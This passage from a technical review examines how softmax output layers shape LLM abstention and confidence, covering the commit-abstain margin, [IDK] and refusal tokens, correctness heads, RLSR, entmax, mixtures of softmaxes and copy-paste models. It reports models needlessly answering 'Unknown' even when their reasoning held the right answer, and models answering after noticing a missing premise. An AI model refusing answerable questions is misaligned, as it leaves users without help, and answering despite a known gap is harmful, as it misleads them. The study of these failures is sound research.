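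If competition under softmax is the problem, giving abstention its own output should help, but if the reward is the problem, different training should help even with the same output layer. Both remedies require the model to have some information about which questions it should not answer.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for this information in the logits for the first token of a response. They collected the tokens with which models begin to abstain, called this set $\mathcal{A}$, and put all other tokens in a set $\mathcal{C}$. The commit-abstain margin is the gap between the best token of each set:

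$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t$$

A positive margin means that the model's best answering token is more likely than its best abstaining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the answering token was about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one.

The researchers tested ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions with no definitive answer, SQuAD 2.0 includes questions whose accompanying text lacks the answer, and MuSiQue requires several steps of reasoning and sometimes omits a needed document. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

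The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. Its average AUROC was 0.811, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, a share that ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

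In the half of the data kept for testing, the models answered 29.6% of the unanswerable questions and abstained on 32.0% of the answerable ones. Making every abstaining token more likely would reduce the first error but increase the second.

### Which parts of the network decide

To find the parts of the network responsible for the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, and to every feedforward block, which processes each position separately. They trained the gates twice to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with added pressure to open all the gates and once with added pressure to close them. Parts whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close count as commitment-promoting, and parts whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open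 count as abstention-promoting. These parts form the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's parts.

The parts of the network that promote committing to an answer tend to come earlier. The margin grows over the first 80% of the layers whether the model ends up wrongly answering or rightly abstaining. It then drops sharply when the model abstains but keeps rising for a while when it answers wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain exists but comes too late and is too weak to overturn the earlier push to answer.

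Their interventions only partly support this account. Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts cut wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. This looks more like a general reluctance to answer than a specific signal that a question is unanswerable. The selection method also suggests this, because it labels a part abstention-promoting when switching that part off makes the two kinds of question easier to tell apart. Removing these parts lowered the AUROC by only 0.03, whereas removing the commitment-promoting parts lowered it by 0.17. So most of the information about answerability seems to be in the parts that push towards answering, which push less when a question is unanswerable.

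### Whether the model knows more than it expresses

The researchers then trained a small network to decide when to abstain, based on how much each part of the circuit contributes to the margin. They left the language model unchanged. The table gives the average share of correct decisions across the ten models and three benchmarks.

| Method | Basis for the decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
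| Margin | Whether the margin is positive | 69% |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meanings of several sampled answers vary | 55% |
| HaloScope | Classifier trained on hidden states | 67% |
| HaMI | Classifier trained on hidden states | 79% |
| Small network, random parts | Contributions of parts outside the circuit | 69% |
| Small network, circuit | Contributions of parts in the circuit | 81% |

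The circuit-based network gained 12.2 percentage points over the margin and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A linear classifier on the same inputs gained 10.6 points, so reading out the information doesn't take much computation.

This is good evidence for an expression failure, because no classifier could have recovered the information if the models had lacked it. The output layer reduces the decision to one number, the dot product of the hidden state and the difference between two rows of the output matrix. The parts that make up the hidden state contain more information than this number does.

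However, the classifier learned from labeled questions, and some of its gain comes from learning what these benchmarks count as unanswerable. The gain was smaller on two datasets it wasn't trained on, averaging 6.9 points. Average accuracy rose from about 87% to 92% on HotpotQA and from 67% to 76% on SelfAware. The study also covers only questions that can't be answered, and a model that detects a missing document may still fail to detect that it has recalled a date incorrectly.

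### When models abstain too readily

Models also abstain on questions they can answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems in which each conclusion was either true or false, then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option that was never correct. Average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, dropping from 61.9% to 23.2% on one dataset. On ordinary four-option exam questions, the extra option made little difference.

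The choice of word hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the random word almost as often, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The logits of abstaining tokens therefore can't be permanently too low for the models to choose them, since even an unrelated word can be chosen once the prompt offers it as a way to abstain.

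Ling and colleagues argue that the models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. When the researchers removed the third option again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on, compared with 50% for guessing. But their accuracy on all the problems was 79%, so they had abstained mainly on harder ones. With the option available, they were right on about 91% of the problems they answered. Whether abstaining was a mistake depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, answering at 66% accuracy raises the expected score when a wrong answer loses one point, but lowers it when a wrong answer loses three.

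Other results are harder to defend as caution. In at least 94.6% of these cases, the models wrongly said the problem was unanswerable. In 40.6% of the abstentions, a separate classifier found the right conclusion in the model's written reasoning, but the model still answered "Unknown". Tests on variants of Olmo-3-7B traced this switch to the later layers, and Ling and colleagues found that instruction tuning produces the tendency.

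### Noticing a missing premise and answering anyway

The opposite mismatch occurs in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave such models problems that lacked a necessary premise. They used another language model to check whether the reasoning detected the gap and whether the final answer abstained. After reinforcement learning that included such problems, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model detected the gap in 77.8% of them but abstained on only 63.6%. It therefore answered at least 18% of the problems in which it had detected a gap. The proportion was almost the same for a DeepSeek model.

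In these cases the information is already in the text, so softmax hasn't hidden it. Gu and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to write first whether the problem is answerable, and to stop reasoning and abstain if it isn't. They start with supervised examples of this format, then use reinforcement learning to reward consistency between the judgment and the final answer. The paper reports that models trained this way abstained in nearly 100% of the cases where they noticed the gap.

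But the reward doesn't train a model to admit ignorance in general. On a problem that has an answer, a wrong answer earns 0 for correctness, and abstaining earns −1. Guessing at a hard but complete problem is therefore always better than abstaining, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues criticize.

A program outside the model can also stop it based on what its reasoning contains. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compiled 102 phrases typical of unanswerable problems, such as "impossible to determine". One of their rules stops the model when the rate of these phrases in its reasoning exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer needs only the model's reasoning on answerable problems. With 99 such examples and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest of their peak rates. The guarantee on false alarms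 assumes that new answerable problems resemble these examples. The method needs neither the model's weights nor its logits, so it also works for closed models.

### A token for "I don't know"

The most direct way to give abstention its own output is to add a token for it. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added one called [IDK], with a randomly initialized row in the output matrix. They then continued pretraining on ordinary text with a modified loss. When the correct next token is the model's top choice, the loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty on any probability given to [IDK]. When it isn't, part of the target moves from the correct token to [IDK]. The share that moves is

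$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right)$$

If a model assigns probability 0.5 to "Germany" and 0.2 to "France" after "Paris is the capital of", then $\lambda = 0.3$, and the target becomes 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for [IDK].

Since $\lambda$ never exceeds one half, [IDK] never has a larger target than the correct token in any single example. It can still become the most likely token, because it receives probability in many examples that the model can't tell apart. Suppose the model gives one candidate a probability of 0.2 and sixteen others 0.05 each, and these probabilities match how often each is correct. One of the sixteen is correct in 80% of examples, and in those $\lambda$ is 0.375. Averaged over all the examples, the target is 0.30 for [IDK], 0.20 for the leading candidate and about 0.03 for each of the others.

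However, the formula can fail when the model is most uncertain. If twenty candidates all have probability 0.05, the correct one ties for first place, so $\lambda$ is zero and no probability moves to [IDK]. The loss also doesn't distinguish a missing fact from a free choice between good words. This matters for longer texts, where many next words would be fine. Cohen and colleagues had to ignore the token when they tested summarization because the model was so likely to produce it.

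They trained Mistral-7B on a billion tokens and tested it on five sets of factual questions, rephrasing the questions where necessary as sentences to complete. The table shows averages over the five sets. Precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct, recall is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
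|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, always answers | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Abstains below a probability threshold | 68.0% | 39.7% | 49.2% |
| Abstains when sampled answers disagree | 73.1% | 44.3% | 54.1% |
| [IDK] token | 76.4% | 44.6% | 55.0% |

The token raised precision by 26 points and lowered recall by 6. Recall fell much more on PopQA, from 35.5% to 20.5%, and the model attempted only about a quarter of the questions. Further training on the same text with the ordinary loss had almost no effect, so the gain in precision didn't come from new knowledge.

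But sampling several answers from the original model and abstaining when they disagree did nearly as well, with no new token and no training. Most of the useful information was therefore already in the original output distribution. The token's advantage is that it needs only one run of the model at test time. (Disagreement between samples worked badly in the study of the commit-abstain circuit, perhaps because a model can give the same unsupported answer to an unanswerable question every time.)

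Adding a token also created new ways for training to fail. In the two smallest Pythia models, the initial probability of [IDK] was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and its gradients enormous. Their predictions became almost uniform, and at the worst point one model got every prediction wrong. Even the larger models learned to predict [IDK] nearly all the time when trained without the cap of one half and the penalty on needless use. Both are failures of learning, and a better starting value for the token's row might prevent the first.

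### Tokens that announce a refusal

*Refusal Tokens* (2024) puts one of two new tokens at the start of every response in the fine-tuning data: [refuse] if the response is a refusal and [respond] if it isn't. The model learns to generate one of these tokens before it writes anything else. A single probability, that of [refuse], then represents all the refusals the model might write, however they are worded.

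The user can also set a threshold for this probability. With a threshold of 0.2, a model that assigns 0.3 to [refuse] and 0.7 to [respond] will output [refuse], even though greedy decoding would choose [respond]. The paper also uses five separate tokens for different kinds of refusal, so each kind can have its own threshold. It notes that a refusal isn't guaranteed to follow a refusal token.

The method needs training responses with labels for refusals, and those labels determine what the token means. If the data contain refusals only for harmful requests, the token won't indicate ignorance. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes an alternative that adds nothing to the model and instead sums the probabilities of the ordinary first tokens of refusals. Someone has to list those tokens by hand, much as Nguyen and colleagues had to assemble the set $\mathcal{A}$.

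### Heads that predict correctness

Another approach keeps the vocabulary unchanged and adds a separate head, a small classifier that takes the hidden states as input and estimates whether an answer is correct. Its score doesn't compete with tokens for probability. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) use an especially simple version in *Correctness Is a Direction*. From fifty labeled examples, they compute the average hidden state for correct answers and subtract the average for incorrect ones. They then score a new answer by how far its hidden state lies in this direction.

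In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this direction picked the right answer more often than the answers' log-probabilities did, by up to 32 points on two sets of exam questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The comparison favors the direction, because it was fitted to labeled examples and the log-probabilities were not. The paper has also carried the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which is a reason for caution about the large gains. The direction also failed to transfer between kinds of task. The directions for factual questions and for truthfulness were nearly perpendicular, so a head trained on one would be of little use for the other.

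A head may also pick up information that is visible in the text anyway. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this with a model that runs the same layers several times. A classifier used the hidden states for the first 48 tokens of a response, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for superficial features of the text and 0.641 for a simple classifier based on word counts. But a fine-tuned language model given only the text predicted correctness better than the word counts did, and the paper concludes that hidden states don't outperform every text-only predictor. The sample was small, with only 45 incorrect answers.

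Such heads often transfer poorly to new subjects. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the spread of a model's attention over the text to predict correctness without any training, and reaches an AUROC of 0.736. According to the paper, a trained hidden-state classifier does about as well when applied to a new domain. The untrained measure worked best on reasoning models, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.82, and less well on Llama-3.1-8B. HaMI transferred better in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, beating the margin by about 5 points on average on the two new datasets.

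### A layer that measures distance from the training data

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, changes the softmax formula itself, so that confidence also depends on how well the input matches the training data. A small network on top of a frozen language model produces its own logits $z'_i$ for a few classes, and their probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{(2 + q)^{d\,z'_i}}{\sum_c (2 + q)^{d\,z'_c}}$$

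The program finds $q$ by counting training examples outward from the nearest, stopping before the first one that is outside the predicted class or was misclassified. The number $d$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower when the nearest example is farther away.

Rewriting the powers with base $e$ shows that this is ordinary softmax with a separate temperature for each input:

$$T = \frac{1}{d\,\ln(2 + q)}$$

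Suppose two classes have logits of 2 and 0. Ordinary softmax gives a confidence of 0.88. With $q = 50$ and $d = 0.9$, the temperature is 0.28 and the confidence is 0.999. With $q = 0$ and $d = 0.1$, the temperature is 14 and the confidence is 0.53. An unfamiliar input gets nearly equal probabilities, and a separate rule rejects it. The layer thus signals ignorance without an abstaining class, even though the probabilities still add up to one.

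Schmaltz tested the method on two tasks, judging whether movie reviews were positive or negative and judging whether factual statements were true or false. The target was at least 95% accuracy on the accepted inputs. The table shows the results for the language model Phi-3.5-mini, with the share of inputs accepted in brackets.

| Test data | Original model's softmax | Small network with softmax | New layer |
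|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, like the training data | 93% (98%) | 99% (84%) | 99% (68%) |
| Social media posts | 78% (96%) | 85% (about 10%) | 100% (under 2%) |
| Newly generated factual statements | 84% (97%) | 87% (41%) | 100% (12%) |

The new layer was reliable on unfamiliar data, but mainly because it rejected almost everything. With Mixtral, a larger model, it rejected every factual statement at the 95% target. Rejecting inputs is better than being confidently wrong, but a deployer would need another way to handle them. The system also has to keep the training examples, or compressed versions of them, for comparison. An earlier paper, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025), proposes building such a layer into a language model so that the model can verify its own responses. The two-class results don't show how well this would work for open-ended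 text.

### Training confidence to rank answers

An abstention rule needs confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this ranking. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on it directly. Selective prediction means answering only the questions on which the model is most confident. The usual measure of performance is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate over every possible number of accepted answers.

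Suppose a model gives four answers, one of them wrong. If the wrong answer has the third-highest confidence, the error rates for accepting the one, two, three or four most confident answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.15. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases.

In their method, called RLSR, the model writes an answer and then a number for its confidence. Training ranks a large batch of answers by confidence and gives the answer at rank $r$ of $n$, counting from the least confident, a weight of

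$$\alpha_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{1}{n - j + 1}$$

The reward is $+\alpha_r$ if the answer is right and $-\alpha_r$ if it is wrong. With four answers, the weights $\alpha_r$ are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for a mistake is about eight times as large at the highest confidence as at the lowest. The model states its confidence in ordinary text, so the output layer stays the same.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining several documents, some of which were missing. They compared RLSR with a reward for correctness alone and with a reward that also penalizes poor calibration.

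| Reward | AURC, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | AURC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

RLSR ranked answers best, and its advantage carried over to other tasks, including programming. The calibration reward gave much lower calibration error but a worse ranking. On questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, the model trained with the correctness reward stated an average confidence of 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. With RLSR, the averages were 0.89 and 0.52.

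Temperature scaling couldn't fix the confidence of the model trained for correctness. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the best temperature was 47.9, which lowered a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.51 and one of 1.0 to 0.62. The value of 47.9 depends partly on where the calculation caps the logit, which is infinite for a confidence of exactly 1. Any single temperature leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged. Only 66.6% of the answers with the highest confidence were correct, so no threshold could reach the target accuracy of 75%.

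RLSR reached 78.9% accuracy on the MedQA test questions, but only by answering 3% of them (30 correct out of 38). The model trained for calibration got 13 of 18 right, or 72.2%. These samples are too small to show that RLSR reliably meets the target or beats the calibration reward on MedQA.

Sampling is again a strong alternative. When Luo and colleagues measured confidence by how many of eight sampled answers agreed, the model trained only for correctness had an AURC of 0.37 on similar questions, better than the 0.44 that RLSR achieved with stated confidence. Combining RLSR with sampling gave 0.35. The correctness-trained model's output distribution therefore contained useful information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect. RLSR makes much of that information available in a single response, which saves computation at test time. The training took about 62 hours on four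 high-end processors.

### Plain fine-tuning with the same output layer

A developer can also train a model to write "I don't know", and the output layer doesn't prevent this from working. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises raised the Qwen model's abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6%, before they changed the response format. Even the models trained with [IDK] sometimes abstained in ordinary words such as "unknown". Of the 200 Mistral responses without a correct answer that Cohen and colleagues examined, 16% did this.

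Fine-tuning can also make abstention worse. Ling and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench*'s finding that fine-tuning lowered abstention performance by 24%, and their own results link instruction tuning to needless abstention. A separate head avoids this risk because it doesn't change the model's answers, but it has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Fine-tuning has the same problem because a model can learn which kinds of question usually call for abstention without learning to detect when it lacks the answer.

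None of these studies isolates the benefit of an added token. Cohen and colleagues compared [IDK] with the original model, with further training on the ordinary loss, and with several ways of measuring the original model's confidence. They didn't train a model to put the same share of probability on an existing word such as "unknown". If that worked equally well, the gain would come from the modified loss, and the extra row in the output matrix would be convenient but unnecessary. If [IDK] did clearly better, that would be evidence that abstention works less well when it shares tokens with ordinary text.

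## Tests of replacements for softmax, including energy-based models

An extra token or classifier leaves the rest of the output layer unchanged. Researchers have also replaced the softmax function, the single matrix of token rows, and the practice of normalizing each token separately. Replacing these parts is the most direct way to test whether they cause a failure. But nearly all the published experiments measured how well the new models predict or write text, so their implications for alignment are mostly inferred.

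### Functions that can output zero

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, can give a token a probability of exactly zero. It treats the logits as a point in space and returns the nearest valid probability distribution. In practice this means subtracting a threshold $\tau$ from every logit and replacing negative results with zero:

$$p_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold is whatever number makes the results add up to one. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, extended this to a family of functions called entmax:

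$$p_i = \max\big((\alpha - 1)z_i - \tau,\ 0\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives sparsemax, and the function approaches softmax as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Every $\alpha$ above 1 can produce exact zeros. For the toy model from the first section, the three functions give these probabilities:

| Token | Logit | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 0.644 | 0.831 | 1 |
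| No | 2 | 0.237 | 0.169 | 0 |
| Unsure | 1 | 0.087 | 0 | 0 |
| end marker | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$, the formula halves the logits to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the threshold is 0.589. "No" gets $(1 - 0.589)^2 = 0.169$, and "Unsure" gets 0 because it falls below the threshold. Sparsemax gives all the probability to the top token once its logit leads by 1, while $\alpha = 1.5$ requires a lead of 2 and softmax never does so at any finite lead.

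If most tokens have zero probability at each step, a model may be able to write only a few complete responses. Peters and colleagues give an example from a model that inflects words. For the past participle of "draw", it gave a positive probability to only three forms: 66.4% to the incorrect "drawed", 32.2% to the correct "drawn" and 1.4% to another.

Replacing softmax with sparsemax in the output layer raised a small recurrent network's accuracy from 93.2% to 94.6% on the larger of two training sets for this task, and from 82.6% to 85.0% on the smaller one.

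In *Sparse Text Generation*, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) applied entmax to longer texts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) on Wikipedia articles, books and dialogue. They compared models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. If a model gave even one correct token a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite, so they first added a small constant to every probability.

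By this measure, entmax and softmax were about equal. Entmax was slightly better on the larger Wikipedia set (13.23 against 13.29) and worse on the smaller one (13.91 against 12.74). Human judges rated 100 completed stories on a five-point scale. They found entmax stories more engaging than those from top-p sampling (3.6 against 3.2) and equally fluent. In conversations with volunteers, the entmax model also scored higher for consistency (3.6 against 3.4).

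These zero probabilities are of limited use for suppressing particular outputs. On the larger Wikipedia set, entmax left a median of 1,210 tokens with a positive probability, compared with 210 for top-p. The model learns which tokens to exclude from its training text, so a developer who wants to exclude a specific token would still have to ban it or train the model against it.

Later work applies the same idea to models that are already trained. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that greedy decoding, softmax, top-k, top-p and sparsemax all solve the same optimisation problem. Each picks the distribution with the highest average score minus a penalty, subject to any limits on which tokens it may use. The methods differ only in the penalty and the limits.

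The same framework led to a new decoder designed to cover the good alternatives when a program draws several samples. At a temperature of 0.9, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on math problems from 53.0% to 71.6%, with about 7% more running time and no training. But replacing softmax only at decoding time can worsen results. When Martins and colleagues used entmax to decode a model fine-tuned with the ordinary loss, the perplexity was 20.69 instead of 13.23.

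### Bringing a token back from zero

Whether a token with exactly zero probability can recover depends on the training method. The usual worry is that it can't, because it gets no gradient. Entmax has its own loss for supervised training, and Peters and colleagues show that the gradient of this loss has the same form as that of cross-entropy: $p_i - 1$ for the correct token and $p_i$ for every other. A correct token at zero therefore still gets a gradient of $-1$.

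Suppose the correct answer in the table is "Unsure" and $\alpha = 1.5$. A unit step raises its logit from 1 to 2 and lowers the logits of "Yes" and "No" to 2.17 and 1.83. The probability of "Unsure" rises from 0 to 0.33, so supervised fine-tuning can easily restore probability to a token that had none.

Reinforcement learning can't directly raise a token's probability from zero, because the policy never samples that token and so never earns a reward for it. Calculating the average reward exactly would not help either, because Peters and colleagues prove that small changes in the logit of such a token have no effect on any probability. If "Unsure" earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0, the gradient would be zero for all four tokens. Under softmax, the same reward would give the logit of "Unsure" a gradient of 0.087 × 0.913 = 0.079, so training would raise it. A model that had learned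 to give abstention a probability of exactly zero would keep it at zero unless some other training happened to raise its logit.

DPO has a different problem, because it uses the logarithm of each response's probability. If a single token has zero probability, the whole response does too, and its logarithm is minus infinity. Preference data would probably contain many such responses, since people or other models often write the responses in it.

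Vanishing gradients can also occur without exact zeros. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, keep softmax but replace cross-entropy with other losses, including one based on the Brier score:

$$S = 2p_y - \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $y$ is the correct token. Like cross-entropy, this score is best on average when the model reports the true probabilities. But its gradient on the correct logit is at most $4p_y$. For a correct token with probability 0.001, this is at most 0.004, compared with 0.999 for cross-entropy. Shao and colleagues report better generation, including from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Those two were existing models that they fine-tuned on instructions, so most correct tokens presumably already had a reasonable probability. The weak gradient should matter more for the smaller translation and summarization models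 that they trained from scratch.

### Mixtures of softmaxes

To get around the rank bound, Yang and colleagues average several softmax distributions. From one hidden state, the network computes $K$ vectors $h_k$ and $K$ weights $\pi_k$ that add up to one, and the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\frac{\exp(w_i \cdot h_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h_k)}$$

In the earlier parallelogram example, a single softmax could not split the probability between "king" and "woman" without giving at least as much to "queen" and "man". A mixture of two softmaxes can, if each has a weight of one half and one puts nearly all its probability on "king" and the other on "woman".

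However, a mixture can't make a token the single most probable one if its row lies inside the hull. In the toy model, the probability of "Unsure" is the geometric mean of those of "No" and the end marker, so it never exceeds their ordinary average. This bound holds in every component, so it also holds after averaging the components, and "Unsure" can't be more probable than both of the others. The same argument works for any interior token, because all components share the same rows.

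Yang and colleagues tested mixtures in recurrent networks of roughly the same size as the softmax versions:

| Data | Parameters, softmax and mixture | Perplexity, softmax | Perplexity, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (news) | 24 and 22 million | 57.3 | 54.4 |
| WikiText-2 | 33 and 35 million | 65.8 | 61.5 |
| One billion words | 119 and 113 million | 42.8 | 37.1 |

These gains seem to come from higher rank. On Penn Treebank, with its vocabulary of 10,000, the log-probability matrix had rank 400 with a single softmax and 9,981 with a mixture of 15 softmaxes. With 3 softmaxes, the rank was 6,467 and perplexity was higher than with 15. Going from 15 to 20 changed rank and perplexity little. Mixing the vectors before a single softmax, which leaves the rank bound in place, gave a perplexity of 57.6, compared with 56.0 for the mixture of softmaxes. Mixtures also brought no gain in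 models that predict single characters, where the vocabulary is small.

This is good evidence about models whose hidden states have a few hundred numbers. Current models have thousands, and Izzo's direct fit to corpus frequencies suggests that their limited rank causes only small errors. Mixtures also made training two to three times slower.

Godey and Artzi argue that mixtures do not remove the gradient bottleneck. A small change to a hidden state of $d$ numbers can move the logits in at most $d$ directions, whatever function computes the logits from it. The error signal that returns to the hidden state therefore also has only $d$ numbers. All $K$ vectors in a mixture come from the same hidden state, so adding components does not add dimensions to this signal.

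The argument is correct, but it applies to every output layer on a hidden state of $d$ numbers, so it can't show that any particular one is harmful. The important difference between output layers is which directions they pass on. A linear layer passes on the same directions in every context, while a mixture passes on directions that vary with the hidden state. Godey and Artzi accept that some functions may pass on a better selection, and they call designing one important future work.

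### Hashed tokens

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the single matrix of token rows with several smaller ones. Each token gets a signature of three or four numbers from fixed hash functions that assign numbers effectively at random. "Cat" might be 12, 40, 56 and "map" 99, 40, 3. The model predicts the numbers one after another, each with its own softmax, and a token's score is the product of their probabilities. A last step discards combinations that match no token and rescales the rest.

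The smallest models were trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text, and the others on 100 billion. The table shows accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Model size | Standard output | Hashed output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 15.3% | 18.8% |
| 1 billion | 30.4% | 35.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.6% | 37.3% |

The hashed model did best on all ten tests at the largest size. However, the standard model with 3 billion parameters did worse on LAMBADA than the one with 1 billion, which suggests that something went wrong in the larger model's training. Each figure comes from a single run. At the smallest size, a standard model with four extra layers did better than the hashed one on most tests.

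Xue and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to a higher bound on rank, which is either the number of values per hash or $d$ times the number of hashes, whichever is smaller. Their own comparisons provide little support for this explanation. In shorter runs with four hashes, increasing the number of values from about 4,000 to 16,000 should roughly double the bound, but accuracy on LAMBADA rose only from 30.3% to 30.9%.

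Hashing would also change how training on one token affects others. Tokens that share a number share part of their output weights, so lowering the score of "cat" would also slightly lower the score of "map" if they shared one. With 32,000 tokens and 16,384 values per hash, each number belongs to about two tokens. These links are random, whereas the links between ordinary rows tend to follow meaning. Hashing also lets a developer add tokens without adding parameters, and the researchers did so for 15,000 tokens in new languages. An abstention token would be easy to add this way, but they didn't test that.

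### A second route for copied tokens

Godey and Artzi designed copy-paste models to give the error signal another way back. About 60% of the tokens in their training text had already appeared earlier in the same context. Their model keeps the usual output layer and adds a second one that points to an earlier position and copies the token there. The final distribution mixes the two:

$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

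The usual output layer sets the weight $\lambda$ through a special copy token, and the copying layer can reduce it when nothing is worth copying. If $\lambda = 0.4$, and the usual layer gives "Paris" a probability of 0.3 while the copying layer gives it 0.9, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54.

The copy-paste models had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens, each alongside a standard model with the same hidden layers. At the largest size, they reached the standard models' final loss 1.25 times faster with ordinary attention, and twice as fast when attention covered only the last 256 tokens. The extra computation was about 3%. After supervised fine-tuning with ordinary attention, the average score on math, coding and instruction following rose from 24.2% to 26.4%, and the score on instruction following alone rose from 41.2%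 to 43.0%.

Copying has fewer options than the vocabulary has tokens, so less of the error signal is lost. The copying layer kept up to 85% of the gradient's length at early positions, while the usual layer lost over 99%. Godey and Artzi give three further reasons to think that this explains the gains:

- Most of the benefit disappeared when they blocked the gradient from the copying layer to the hidden layers.
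- Models that read and write bytes, which have no softmax bottleneck, gained nothing.
- The copy-paste model learned the repeated-symbol language with up to 512,000 symbols, where the standard model reached only 34% accuracy.

The last result is weak evidence, because the task is entirely copying and the new layer has copying built in. Blocking the gradient also stops the hidden layers from learning to support the copying layer, which could by itself remove the benefit. The byte-level result is harder to dismiss, although copying a single byte is less useful than copying a word.

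A test by Murugan casts some doubt on the underlying theory. Murugan increased the vocabulary from 256 to 4,096 by adding output tokens that were never correct, which left the text unchanged. The loss hardly moved (2.259 and 2.264), even though the ratio of vocabulary to hidden dimension rose sixteenfold. Murugan also found that the share of the gradient that survives did not reliably predict how well a model would learn. These findings don't rule out the theory, because the models were tiny and unused tokens differ from real ones.

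A copying layer would make it harder to suppress a word. If a developer edited the row of "Paris" so that the usual layer never produced it, the model in the example above would still give it a probability of 0.36. Godey and Artzi warn that such models may reproduce sensitive or copyrighted material from their input more faithfully.

### Training and sampling an energy-based model

The designs so far still normalize each token separately. An energy-based model can instead give a whole response $y$ a single number, its energy, with low energy for good responses:

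$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x, y))}{Z(x)}$$

Training such a model on real text is hard. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla E(x, y_{\text{real}}) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\nabla E(x, y)]$$

so each step lowers the energy of a real text and raises that of the texts the model would write itself. The second term needs fair samples from the model, which are as hard to get as the partition function $Z(x)$.

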